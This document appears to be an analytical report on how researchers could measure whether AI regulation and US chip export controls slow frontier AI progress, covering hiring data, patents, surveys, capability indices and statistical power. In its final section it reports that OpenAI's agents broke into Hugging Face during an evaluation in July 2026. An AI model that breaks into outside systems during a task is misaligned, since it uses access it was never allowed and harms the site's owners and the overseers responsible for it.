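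In a second paper on the ban, *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, the same team found that Italian analysts used less AI and issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies. Poorer information about the companies could therefore explain some of the price reaction.

Regulatory uncertainty can also lower share prices without lowering expected profits. In *Artificial Intelligence, Opportunity, and Regulatory Uncertainty*, Shen (2025) argues that this uncertainty increases companies' political risk, so investors demand higher returns. Suppose investors expect a company to earn €10 a share every year. If they start to demand a return of 8.5% instead of 8%, the share price falls from €125 to about €118. A researcher might mistake this 6% fall for the cost of compliance.

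Share prices also leave out much of frontier AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies while the EU negotiated the AI Act, and Google was part of Alphabet, which earns most of its money from advertising. If frontier AI makes up 10% of a conglomerate's value and a law reduces the value of that part by 5%, the share price falls by 0.5%, a quarter of the normal daily variation in the example above. A law could also raise the value of AI labs while slowing progress. If it made every leading lab wait three months before its next training run, the labs might save billions without losing customers.

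### Job advertisements and LinkedIn data

A company can withdraw a job advertisement overnight, so advertisements may respond to a law before employment does. Researchers who compare the number of advertisements asking for AI skills in regulated and unregulated places should sort them by type of work, because the AI Act also creates work in documentation and model evaluation, and many of those advertisements will mention AI. If a lab replaces ten advertisements for engineers with ten for compliance staff, the total doesn't change even though the lab is recruiting fewer people to improve its models.

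The most quoted measure of AI hiring comes from OECD.AI, the OECD's AI policy site, and uses data from LinkedIn. In essence, the index is

index = growth of AI-skilled hiring − growth of all hiring

The index is +8 if AI hiring grows by 5% while all hiring shrinks by 3%, and also if AI hiring shrinks by 5% while all hiring shrinks by 13%. Bertamini and colleagues point out that users can't tell these cases apart, because the two underlying counts aren't public. A law that reduced hiring in the rest of the economy could therefore appear to increase AI hiring.

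The next table gives their median values of the index across 27 European countries.

| 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.30 | 1.48 | 3.43 | −1.31 | −4.93 | −4.32 | 6.80 | 7.96 |

A researcher who used the 2021 proposal of the AI Act as the treatment date would find that the average fell by 6.3 points between 2018–2020 and 2021–2023, while one who used 2024, when the Act entered into force, would find a rise of 10.9 points. Neither result is good evidence about the Act, because the figures have no comparison group and hiring in Europe slowed generally in 2022 and 2023.

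Bertamini and colleagues used the index to study employment in general, but their results suggest that it can show little about a law's effects. Their main sample had 24 countries, but a few volatile ones dominated the estimate, and by one measure the sample was only as informative as 2.3 equally influential countries. The minimum detectable effect was 1.8 to 4.5 times the effect they estimated. Two versions of the index also differed in sign in at least 81 of 208 country-years. Their regression included a policy score, which had no clear association with employment growth. The score rose by one point when the AI Act entered into force, but a national AI strategy also earned a point, so the score mixed regulation with support for AI.

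LinkedIn-based migration figures count the net movement of people with AI skills per 10,000 members. If 20 of them leave a country with 200,000 members, the rate falls by one point. The same fall takes 2,000 departures in a country with 20 million members, so the loss of an entire frontier team might not be visible there.

Researchers could instead list the people who worked at leading labs before a law and follow their careers. Suppose 2,000 of them worked in the EU and 5% normally left each year. A rise to 6% would mean 20 extra departures, but the difference in departures between two ordinary years would have a standard deviation of about 14. Even this more direct method would therefore need several years of data unless the effect was large.

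### Addresses on patents

Patents record where inventors live and where the applicant, usually a company, is based. Tomić and Dragičević used these addresses to test the claim that European researchers invent things for American companies to patent. They found more AI patents with US inventors and EU applicants than the other way round.

| AI patents | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
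| Invented in the US, filed by EU applicants | 80.9 | 107.8 | 101.2 | 102.3 | 98.3 |
| Invented in the EU, filed by US applicants | 33.5 | 70.4 | 72.2 | 65.8 | 76.6 |
| Difference | 47.4 | 37.4 | 29.0 | 36.5 | 21.7 |

The counts include fractions because the paper divides each patent among its inventors and applicants. Tomić and Dragičević interpret the difference of 22 to 47 patents a year as a net flow of AI talent from the United States to the EU, but the difference can arise without anyone moving. For example, a German company with a laboratory in California will file patents with American inventors, which is evidence that European companies do research in America.

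The comparison also misses the usual form of brain drain. If a French researcher moves to San Francisco and joins an American company, their new patents list a US inventor address and a US applicant, so they don't appear in either flow. Tracking each inventor's address across patents would reveal such moves. Even on the paper's own measure, the trend is unfavourable to the EU. The difference fell by more than half in four years because patents with EU inventors and US applicants more than doubled.

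These figures are particularly weak evidence about frontier researchers. A researcher whose lab keeps its methods secret instead of patenting them isn't in the data. A net flow of a few dozen patents could also come from a handful of corporate labs. The data end in 2022, before the EU agreed on the AI Act.

### What companies say in surveys

Surveys can ask companies directly whether a law caused a delay. FII Institute cites a survey of more than 1,000 technology companies in which nearly 60% of EU and UK developers reported launch delays, and a third said they had removed features to comply. Sixty percent reported delayed access to frontier models. GovAI found that labs delayed or withheld only 11% of releases in the EU. Both can be true because the survey figure is a share of respondents and GovAI's is a share of releases. If each release independently has an 11% chance of being late or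 missing, a company that wants to use eight of them has a 61% chance of missing or waiting for at least one.

Companies' answers may be strategic, as with their explanations for late launches. In 2025, according to Vestbee, over thirty founders and investors signed an open letter warning that the AI Act would discourage investment. They may be right, but they would also benefit from a weaker law. ActuIA, an AI news site, describes a survey of 113 European start-ups and seven venture capital funds. The survey's organisers shared the results with members of the European Parliament while the Act was still a draft. Only 65% of the start-ups had known about the law before the survey, so the rest were predicting the effects of rules they had just heard of.

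A survey can mislead even when companies answer honestly, if those with the most trouble are the most likely to reply. Vinals Musquera and Brennen note that response rates in innovation surveys are often low. Suppose a law causes serious problems for 20% of companies, and 30% of those companies answer the survey, compared with 10% of the others. About 43% of the companies that answer would then report serious problems.

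A list experiment can test whether companies answer strategically. The researcher gives half the companies, chosen at random, a list of four possible reasons for delays, such as missing staff or a shortage of chips, and asks only how many applied to them. The other half get the same list with regulation added. No company has to say which reasons applied, so there is less pressure to give a particular answer. If the averages are 1.9 and 2.2, about 30% of the companies counted regulation as a reason. If 60% blame regulation when asked directly, many are probably overstating its role.

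A company has a reason to stress the cost of regulation to lawmakers and play it down to investors, so researchers can also compare what it tells each group. The best way to check claims about relocation is to contact the same founders again. The survey of British founders considering a headquarters abroad would be much more informative if someone checked two years later how many had moved.

### Effects too small to see in capital spending

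Much of the money behind frontier AI comes from a few very large companies, and a modest effect of regulation would be hard to detect in their budgets. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% from about $410 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. A law that reduced the total by 1% would remove about $7 billion, which is less than the $10 billion spread in Alphabet's plan alone. In July 2026 Alphabet raised that plan to between $195 billion and $205 billion, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Alphabet's stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again*.

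A study would also need to estimate what the four companies would have spent without the law. If a forecaster had expected growth of 70% instead of 77%, the estimate would have been about $28 billion too low, four times the effect of the law in this example. There is no obvious comparison group either, because all four companies operate worldwide.

A 1% cut in capital spending would probably reduce compute too little to slow frontier progress much. If it made a training run 1% smaller, the delay would be about a day and a half by the earlier formula, and a 10% cut would mean a delay of about two weeks. Three months of compulsory testing would delay a model much more but might not change capital spending at all.

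## Chip export controls on China as a test of the methods

A 1% cut in compute is too small to detect, but the United States has tried to impose a much larger one on China. In October 2022 it banned exports to China of any AI chip at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, which dates from 2020. According to McGuire's Council on Foreign Relations commentary, *China's AI Chip Deficit*, the aim was to hinder China's ability to develop and run AI models at scale. Because the controls have a known date and a declared aim, and restrict an input that every leading lab needs, the usual methods should detect a slowdown here if they can detect one anywhere.

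The export controls restrict trade, while the AI Act and the American state laws set rules for developers. A lab can stockpile chips or buy smuggled ones, but it has no similar way around a required safety assessment. The Chinese government also has a strong incentive to help its companies evade the controls. An estimate of how much the controls slowed China therefore can't be used to predict the size of the AI Act's effect. But many of the measurement problems are the same, because companies act before the rules take effect, comply only partly, and have no close unregulated equivalent to compare them with.

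The strength of the controls has also changed over time. The table lists some of the main changes, drawn from McGuire, Woodward and Rogoyski, and The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Ban on exporting chips at or above the level of the A100 |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips |
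| January 2025 | Framework that also covered the weights of the most advanced closed models; rescinded in May |
| December 2025 | Plan to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China |
| November 19, 2026 | Licences for large amounts of computing power that Chinese companies use in overseas data centres |

Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues calculate in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) that the best controlled chips were 23.6 times as powerful as the best uncontrolled ones, and that recent policy changes cut the ratio to 3.54. A regression with a single variable that switches from 0 to 1 in October 2022 would treat both situations as the same policy.

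Whether the controls worked can also depend on the outcome measured. Miller (2025), in *US Chip Export Controls and China's AI*, proposes judging them by China's chipmaking, the sophistication of its models and its share of the market for AI infrastructure. The controls could easily succeed on one of these measures and fail on another.

### Seven months or 2.7%

Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14, according to Epoch AI. Stanford University's AI Index 2026 calls the gap effectively closed, with an American lead of 2.7% in March 2026. Both findings could be true, because Epoch AI measures the gap in time and the AI Index measures it in score.

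In December 2025 the best Chinese models in Epoch's data scored about 145 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154. The gap of about 9 points is less than 6%, but it equals more than seven months of progress at 14 points a year. The percentage also depends on the scale's zero point. If Epoch added 1,000 points to every score, the gap would shrink to under 1% without any change in the models.

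Easy tests also make the gap look smaller. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, compared the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro with OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 97% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming) | 81% | 74% |
| PortBench (programming, unpublished) | 78% | 44% |

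CAISI estimated that DeepSeek's model was about eight months behind across all the tests CAISI ran, though on mathematics alone it appeared to have caught up. On the tests that DeepSeek chose for its own report, the lag was about two months. DeepSeek acknowledged a lag of three to six months, according to CFR, the think tank that published McGuire's commentary.

More recent estimates of the score gap range from around 3% to 28%. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of 6% for June. In July Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 in one coding comparison. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) treated this as a turning point, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model well below the frontier in cybersecurity. In October *China narrowing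 AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3%. By late November the best Chinese model scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, a gap of 28%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*. The index had just changed its methodology, which accounts for some of the difference.

Estimates of the lag in months have been steadier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, matched an American model from the previous December. Tom's Hardware cites an Epoch estimate of six to seven months for its successor, GLM 5.3, and says the lag could reach nine. For 2026, six to eight months seems the best estimate of the overall lag.

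### Why the gap isn't the effect

The effect of the controls is the difference between the seven-month lag and the lag Chinese labs would have had without them. If they would have trailed by three months anyway, the controls set them back four months, and if they would have trailed by nine, the controls helped them. Epoch's series isn't enough to tell which happened because it starts in 2023, a few months after the controls did, which leaves almost no earlier period in which to check whether Chinese labs were already catching up or falling behind. The United States had also restricted individual Chinese companies for years before 2022, so even a longer series wouldn't have a baseline free of restrictions.

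Money is another possible reason for the gap. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, and McGuire reports that American cloud companies invest seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors. But McGuire thinks Chinese companies invest little mainly because they can't get enough chips. If he is right, the export controls work partly by reducing investment, and a study that adjusted for investment would miss that part of their effect.

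Talent, by contrast, may be narrowing the gap between Chinese and American labs. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, most leading AI researchers worldwide took their first degree at a Chinese university, and a growing number now stay in China for their careers. Comparing public models can also understate the gap, because most Chinese labs publish the weights of their best models, while American labs sometimes hold theirs back, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

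The controls may also affect the American labs in the comparison. When Nvidia can't sell a chip in China, an American lab may get it instead, and the chip then counts twice in the gap, as a project does when it moves abroad. Lost sales could instead hurt American labs by leaving chipmakers less money for research, although Abiri cites a study of thirty firms that found no harm to innovation.

The hardest problem is that Chinese labs learn from American ones. They read about methods that already work, and some allegedly use distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's answers. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if its labs couldn't follow the Americans this closely. If the lag depends on copying, the supply of chips may hardly affect it. Suppose looser controls would let Chinese labs cut their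 lag from 14 months to ten through their own research. If copying already keeps them within seven months of the frontier, the observed lag might stay at seven.

### Chips and data centres

The effect on compute is easier to see than the effect on capability. Epoch estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself. The ratio is about seven to one. 80,000 Hours gives 16 to one, more than twice as high, perhaps because the two estimates count different years or different owners.

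Smuggling makes China's total compute especially uncertain. Epoch estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled through 2025. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that this unit is a chip's peak speed divided by that of Nvidia's H100. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's compute, which implies a total of roughly 2 million. If non-smuggled compute is held fixed, the total ranges from 1.6 million to 2.9 million.

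Researchers can look for smuggling by comparing two countries' records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch considers the $3.2 billion difference consistent with smuggling, though mismatched records can have innocent causes.

Satellite images provide a separate check, because AI data centres need a lot of visible cooling equipment. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported on a Huawei site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. *Huawei Horinger* estimates the site's computing capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, 7% of that of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Builders began clearing the land in October 2023, the first building was running by June 2025, and capacity quadrupled between then and August 2026. A study that stopped at the end of 2025 would have missed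 most of that growth. China's total capacity can't be measured from one site, though, and Chinese companies may spread their chips over more places.

Huawei's output is small as well. Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, which is less than 4% of the 23 million H100 equivalents it expects from Nvidia. Even this output depends partly on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. With only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Stockpiles delay the effect of the controls, so a study of the first few years could easily underestimate it.

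These figures allow a rough estimate of how much the controls slowed Chinese labs. Before the controls began, China provided 20–25% of Nvidia's revenue, according to McGuire. If China had received the same share of the world's AI compute since 2022, instead of 10%, its labs would have had two to two and a half times as much. That difference equals three to four months of progress under the earlier formula for compute and efficiency. The estimate assumes that training runs would have grown in proportion and that scarcity didn't change how efficiently the labs work. It also leaves out copying, which could hide much of the loss.

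### Companies on the Entity List

The effects of the controls on individual companies can be measured against a proper comparison group. The Entity List names foreign companies that need a licence for almost any American technology, and the US government applies a presumption of denial in most Chinese cases. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, compared 149 Chinese companies on the list with similar companies that were not on it, using accounts from 2012 to 2024.

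The companies joined the list in different years, so the study uses a staggered difference-in-differences design, with a separate comparison for each year of listing. For example, it compares the change from 2018 to 2021 at companies listed in 2019 with the change over the same years at companies still unlisted in 2021, weighted to resemble the listed ones. It repeats this for every pair of years and averages the results.

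| Outcome | Average effect of listing |
|---|---|
| Intangible assets, such as patents and licences | −61% |
| Revenue | −58% |
| Cash | −51% |
| Total assets | −36% |
| Employees | −33% |
| Profit and solvency | No significant change |

Albertson and colleagues conclude that listing makes companies smaller but doesn't usually drive them out of business. The evidence that companies survive is weaker than the evidence that they shrink, because the study includes only companies with at least three years of accounts after listing, which excludes any that went bankrupt sooner. The sample also covers only about 12% of the 1,227 Chinese entries on the list.

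The loss of revenue grows from 35% in the first year to 82% in the fifth. This increase may reflect a change in which companies are measured rather than a worsening effect on the same ones, since only companies listed before 2020 have five years of data after their listing. Some of the lost sales may also have moved to new companies under the same owners, which Albertson and colleagues couldn't track. If so, the estimate overstates the damage to Chinese industry.

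The study shows that the method can detect a large effect when there are many companies and many dates. But it provides little evidence about the chip controls, because the accounts end in 2024 and the three-year rule leaves out companies listed after 2022. Revenue is also a poor proxy for innovation, because a company can shrink and still do more research. Albertson and colleagues cite several papers in which listed companies increased their research and patenting, and another in which a 2007 US export rule raised exposed Chinese companies' research spending by roughly 50%.

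### Did scarcity make Chinese labs more efficient?

Chinese labs' own reports are the first evidence that the controls hold China back. According to McGuire, DeepSeek has repeatedly named compute as its biggest constraint, most recently in a technical paper of December 2025. DeepSeek would benefit from looser controls, which is a reason to doubt its claim, but its plans are consistent with it. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek intends to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia to run its models and has no current plans to train on them. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training, partly because the software for Chinese chips is full of bugs and poorly documented.

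On the other side, Abiri quotes a Brookings commentary's claim that the controls "may actually be accelerating" Chinese progress by forcing engineers to do more with limited compute. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found some evidence of such a response. Around major US policy events, weekly forks (working copies) of language-model projects on GitHub rose by 0.143 per project for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States. After the 2022 controls, Chinese research also shifted towards model compression and other ways of saving compute.

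The difference of 0.131 amounts to one extra fork per project every seven or eight weeks. Jin and colleagues describe it as an association, and the timing makes its cause harder to identify, because OpenAI launched ChatGPT less than two months after the 2022 controls. A worldwide rush into language models could have drawn in more new developers in China than in the United States. Forks also measure activity, and a project can attract many forks without improving anyone's best model.

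Epoch's data allow a more direct comparison of efficiency. Alibaba's Qwen3 model of July 2025 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b of August 2025 were trained with almost the same estimated compute, 4.8 and 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations. Qwen3 scored 145.3 on the ECI and gpt-oss-120b scored 139.6. This suggests that Chinese labs use compute well, but it doesn't show that the controls made them do so. Gpt-oss-120b was also not OpenAI's best model, and the compute estimate for Qwen3 could be wrong by a factor of 10. A lab that trains its model on the answers of stronger models will also look efficient, because the estimate excludes the compute used to develop those models.

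The controls could have sped China up only if the extra efficiency they prompted outweighed the lost compute. If they halved the compute of Chinese labs, scarcity would have to make those labs more than twice as efficient as they would otherwise have been. At the usual threefold improvement a year, a doubling takes nearly eight months of additional algorithmic progress. Some offset is likely, but a complete one seems unlikely, especially as labs with plenty of chips also want to save compute. The controls have probably slowed Chinese labs by a few months at most so far. This estimate is based on rough numbers, and no study has established it.

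### An observation that would separate the two readings

The November 2026 rule offers a better test than the original controls because it should affect some Chinese labs more than others. The Business Times reports that Moonshot rents the computing power for its training and prefers overseas providers. Moonshot has had a major release every six months and reportedly expects the interval to grow to 12 months or longer if it loses all overseas access. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might then come out around mid-2027 instead of in January.

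A researcher could compare Moonshot with Chinese labs that train mainly on chips inside the country, recording both training compute and capability. If the rule halved Moonshot's training compute and scarcity had no effect on efficiency, Moonshot should lose about three months of progress relative to the other labs. If it kept pace on half the compute, greater efficiency would have made up for the loss. A release date alone wouldn't show whether this had happened, because Moonshot might also release a model on time by finding other chips, and it is already trying to rent more in Europe.

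American labs have been tightening their defences against distillation at the same time, which could slow the same companies. Z.ai missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5. A rule that began on November 19 can hardly explain why the model wasn't already finished, and one of The Business Times' sources partly blames the distillation defences. The comparison labs would therefore need to depend on distillation about as much as Moonshot does. With so few labs, the result would be suggestive at best, but researchers could write down the predictions before they know the outcome.

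Loosening the controls would provide the reverse test. If some Chinese labs got large numbers of H200s and then gained on both the frontier and their domestic rivals, a shortage of chips had probably been holding them back.

### From chips to disclosure laws

Four years after the controls began, experts still disagree about whether they slowed Chinese AI at all. A disclosure law takes no chips away from anyone, so its effect on frontier capability will probably be even harder to detect. The data a study needs grows with the inverse square of the effect size. Detecting a one-month delay therefore takes about 16 times as many independent observations as detecting a four-month delay with the same noise, but there is only one frontier to observe.

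The inference is weaker for other outcomes, because part of the difficulty is specific to the controls. Smugglers hide their shipments, and Chinese labs can copy a leader. By contrast, a disclosure law leaves dated public documents, and similar laws start at different times in different states. GovAI was able to document late releases in Europe, so researchers who measure the right outcome can detect the effects of a rule such as data protection law, which restricts AI far less directly than a chip ban does.

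Hardly anyone doubts that China has much less compute than the United States. The dispute over the controls is mostly about how much this reduces the capability of Chinese models. A disclosure law might similarly have a clear effect on compliance staff or release dates but an uncertain effect on the models themselves. In one respect, a slowdown at the frontier should be easier to see than one in China, because the leading lab has nobody ahead of it to copy.

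## Extrapolating capability trends past a regulatory date

If a law slows every leading lab, researchers have no comparison group and have to compare the frontier with its own past. The main option for the world frontier is an interrupted time series, which measures how far later models fall short of the earlier trend. However, it can't separate the law's effect from the effects of other changes around the same date, such as the change in training compute with GPT-5.

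### Level and slope

The usual equation is

*Y*(*t*) = *a* + *b* × *t* + *c* × *After*(*t*) + *d* × *t* × *After*(*t*) + error

Time *t* is measured in years from the law's date, so it is negative before the law. The variable *After* is 0 before that date and 1 from then on. The old trend is *a* + *b* × *t*, where *a* is its level on the law's date and *b* is its slope. The law's apparent effect is a change in level, *c*, and a change in slope, *d*.

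In this invented example, the old trend is at 140 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) when the law takes effect and rises by 14 points a year. The value of *c* is −1 and the value of *d* is −2.

| Years after the law | Old trend | With the law | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 140 | 139 | −1 |
| 1 | 154 | 151 | −3 |
| 2 | 168 | 163 | −5 |
| 3 | 182 | 175 | −7 |

An extra month of testing for every new model would mostly change the level of the capability trend, while a rule that left labs with less compute each year would change its slope. The equation also assumes that both changes begin on the law's date. If the effect starts years later, a single straight line fitted to the whole period after the law understates the eventual slowdown.

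### Which trend would have continued

The method needs the right value of *b*, which researchers disagree about. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives three doubling times for the time horizon, depending on the year the data start. If the horizon grows eightfold in the year after a law, it has doubled three times.

| Data since | Doubling time | Growth predicted for one year | What an eightfold year looks like |
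|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 62% speed-up |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 8% speed-up |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 27% slowdown |

The percentages compare numbers of doublings. All three baselines are defensible, since a longer series has more data and a shorter one is closer to current conditions, but the choice of baseline changes even the sign of the law's estimated effect.

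The forecast also depends on the choice of tasks. Before METR revised its test suite, it put the doubling time since 2024 at 109 days, which predicts tenfold growth in a year instead of 17-fold. The revision added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. It lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, although the models had not changed.

Some doublings of the time horizon are also easier than others. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking them 2 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about 5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour nine months later. The fast trend since 2024 includes most of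 this easier range, so growth might well have slowed afterwards even without a law.

Errors in the human completion times seem to be a smaller problem. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the treatment of these times and found that the doubling time changed by at most 10%, although individual horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3. A 10% error is small enough for most purposes, but if the doubling time is 89 days, it changes the predicted growth over a year to 13-fold or 24-fold, depending on its direction. ErnestScribbler also couldn't test whether METR's human testers were stronger on the harder tasks, which could change the trend itself.

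The ECI has a shorter history and the same problem. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* divides the index by date and finds a slope of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. Dividing it by model type instead gives 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the rest. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* links the acceleration to reasoning models and to greater use of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets a reward for success. Since one technical change roughly doubled the slope, another could easily hide the effect of a regulation, and a slowdown caused by the exhaustion of a technique could be mistaken for a regulation's effect.

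Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested which kind of curve predicts progress best. The researchers fitted eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date, to the data up to a certain date. They measured how well each curve predicted the next six months, then added another AI model to the data and repeated the test. On the ECI, METR's horizon and an index of mathematics tests, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Several accelerating curves did almost as well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a precise growth rate.

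On the fourth measure, which uses unusual machine-learning problems, a single straight line fit best. But only about a year of the data predates reasoning models, and Epoch AI warns that the test had limited power to detect a break. On the other measures, the slope doubled or tripled at the break. If a year of data may be too little to detect a change that large, it is too little to detect the effect of a law that slows progress by a tenth.

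### One year of general-purpose duties

The equation can be applied to the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, which began on August 2, 2025. Epoch AI's table lists 13 reasoning models that set a new ECI record between September 2024 and June 2026. Five came out before the duties began and eight after. An ordinary least-squares fit gives these results.

| | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
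|---|---|---|
| Slope before the duties | 14.4 points a year | 10.3 to 18.5 |
| Change in level | −1.7 points | −4.5 to +1.0 |
| Change in slope | +2.2 points a year | −3.0 to +7.5 |

Someone could cite the change in level, which is equivalent to a delay of about six weeks, as evidence that the Act slowed progress, or cite the change in slope as evidence of the opposite. Neither change is statistically significant, and they cancel out by the end of the data. The line through the first five records reaches 162.6 points in June 2026, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5.

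That near-perfect match is partly luck. The old trend is based on only five records, so the prediction for June 2026 has a margin of error of about 6 points, or five months of progress, in either direction. The apparent drop in level is also largely due to GPT-5 Pro, which came out in October 2025 and scored about 2 points below the overall trend. The Commission couldn't yet fine anyone during this period, so even a precise estimate would be weak evidence about the effect of strict enforcement.

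### The smallest slowdown a study could find

The minimum detectable effect depends on how many models set records, over how long, and how widely their scores scatter. Suppose *n* record models appear at even intervals over *T* years, and their scores scatter around the trend line with a standard deviation of *s* points. The standard error of the slope is then roughly

slope error = *s* × √12 ÷ (*T* × √*n*)

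The √12 appears because dates spaced evenly over a period *T* have a standard deviation of *T* ÷ √12. Doubling *T* halves the error, while doubling the number of data points, *n*, reduces it by only 29%.

Take *s* = 1, with 15 records in the two years before a law and 12 in the year after it. The slope error is 0.45 points a year before the law and 1.0 after it. The error of the difference between the slopes is

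√(0.45² + 1.0²) ≈ 1.1 points a year

The true change must be about 2.8 times this error to give an 80% chance of a result significant at the 5% level. Significance requires 1.96 times the error, and raising the chance of reaching it to 80% requires another 0.84. The minimum detectable effect is therefore about 3.1 points a year, or 22% of the normal 14. With 24 records over two years after the law, it falls to 1.6 points a year, or 11%.

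These assumptions are slightly generous. A straight line through all 13 of Epoch AI's reasoning records has a slope of 14.2 points a year and a scatter of *s* = 1.16, which raises the two limits to 25% and 13%. The assumed twelve records a year is also higher than the rate in the table, which is about seven a year (13 records in 21 months). The next table shows the smallest detectable slowdown under several assumptions, always with 15 records in the two years before the law.

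| Records after the law | *s* = 1 | *s* = 1.16 | *s* = 1.16, correlated records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 in one year | 22% | 25% | 44% |
| 7 in one year | 28% | 32% | 55% |
| 24 in two years | 11% | 13% | 23% |
| 14 in two years | 13% | 15% | 26% |

A 32% slowdown over one year and a 15% slowdown over two years both leave the frontier almost four months behind trend. A law would probably have to delay the frontier by roughly that much for researchers to detect the effect with this kind of study, even if the records were independent.

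They may not be. The formula counts every record as a fresh piece of evidence, but six of the 13 belong to the GPT-5 family. If a new training method lifts one of these models above the trend, it probably lifts the next one too. Errors in the index can have the same effect, because a misjudged benchmark can shift several top models at once. When neighbouring records have a correlation of *ρ*, the number of independent records is roughly

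effective number = *n* × (1 − *ρ*) ÷ (1 + *ρ*)

With *ρ* = 0.5, 12 records carry only as much information as four independent ones, and every limit rises by a factor of about 1.7, as the last column shows. The correlation in Epoch AI's data is 0.03, but with so few records the true value could plausibly be anywhere between −0.5 and +0.6, so a correlation of 0.5 can't be ruled out.

A series that includes only record scores also leaves out models that come close. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, both from July 2026, are missing because they scored 161.1 and 161.6, just short of Claude Fable 5. If a law slowed progress, more models would fall short, leaving the researcher with fewer data points for the period after it took effect. Recording the best available score every day would produce more data points, but 365 daily scores contain no more information than the handful of releases behind them.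 A researcher who entered *n* = 365 into the formula would get a misleadingly small error.

All the scores should also come from the same edition of the index. GPT-5.5 Pro scores 159.4 in Epoch AI's data on open-weight models but 161.7 in its frontier table. The difference is twice the normal scatter and equals two months of progress. Researchers who took "before" scores from one edition and "after" scores from another could mistake a statistical revision for the effect of a law.

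### The voluntary pauses of 2026

Some leading labs deliberately slowed down in the summer of 2026, which makes it possible to check whether the method would detect a real slowdown. OpenAI announced on August 18 that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. According to its post *Path to Astra* (2026), it also kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28. The pause followed a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had suspended riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, according to the Associated Press, OpenAI paused training of its latest models until it had better safeguards.

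Even a complete halt would have been hard to see. If every leading lab had stopped all its work for two weeks, the frontier would have lost

14 points a year × 14 ÷ 365 ≈ 0.5 points

This is less than half of the normal scatter around the trend. With 15 records before the halt, 12 after it and an unchanged slope, the smallest one-off loss that a study would probably detect is about 2.4 points. The entire frontier would have to make no progress for two months to lose that much.

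The August pauses probably slowed progress much less per week than a complete halt would have, because they covered certain kinds of training and other research could continue. A pause at one lab also affects the frontier only if that lab would have set the next record. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which may have removed a record from the public data. But the model existed, so its absence from the index would make capabilities look lower than they were.

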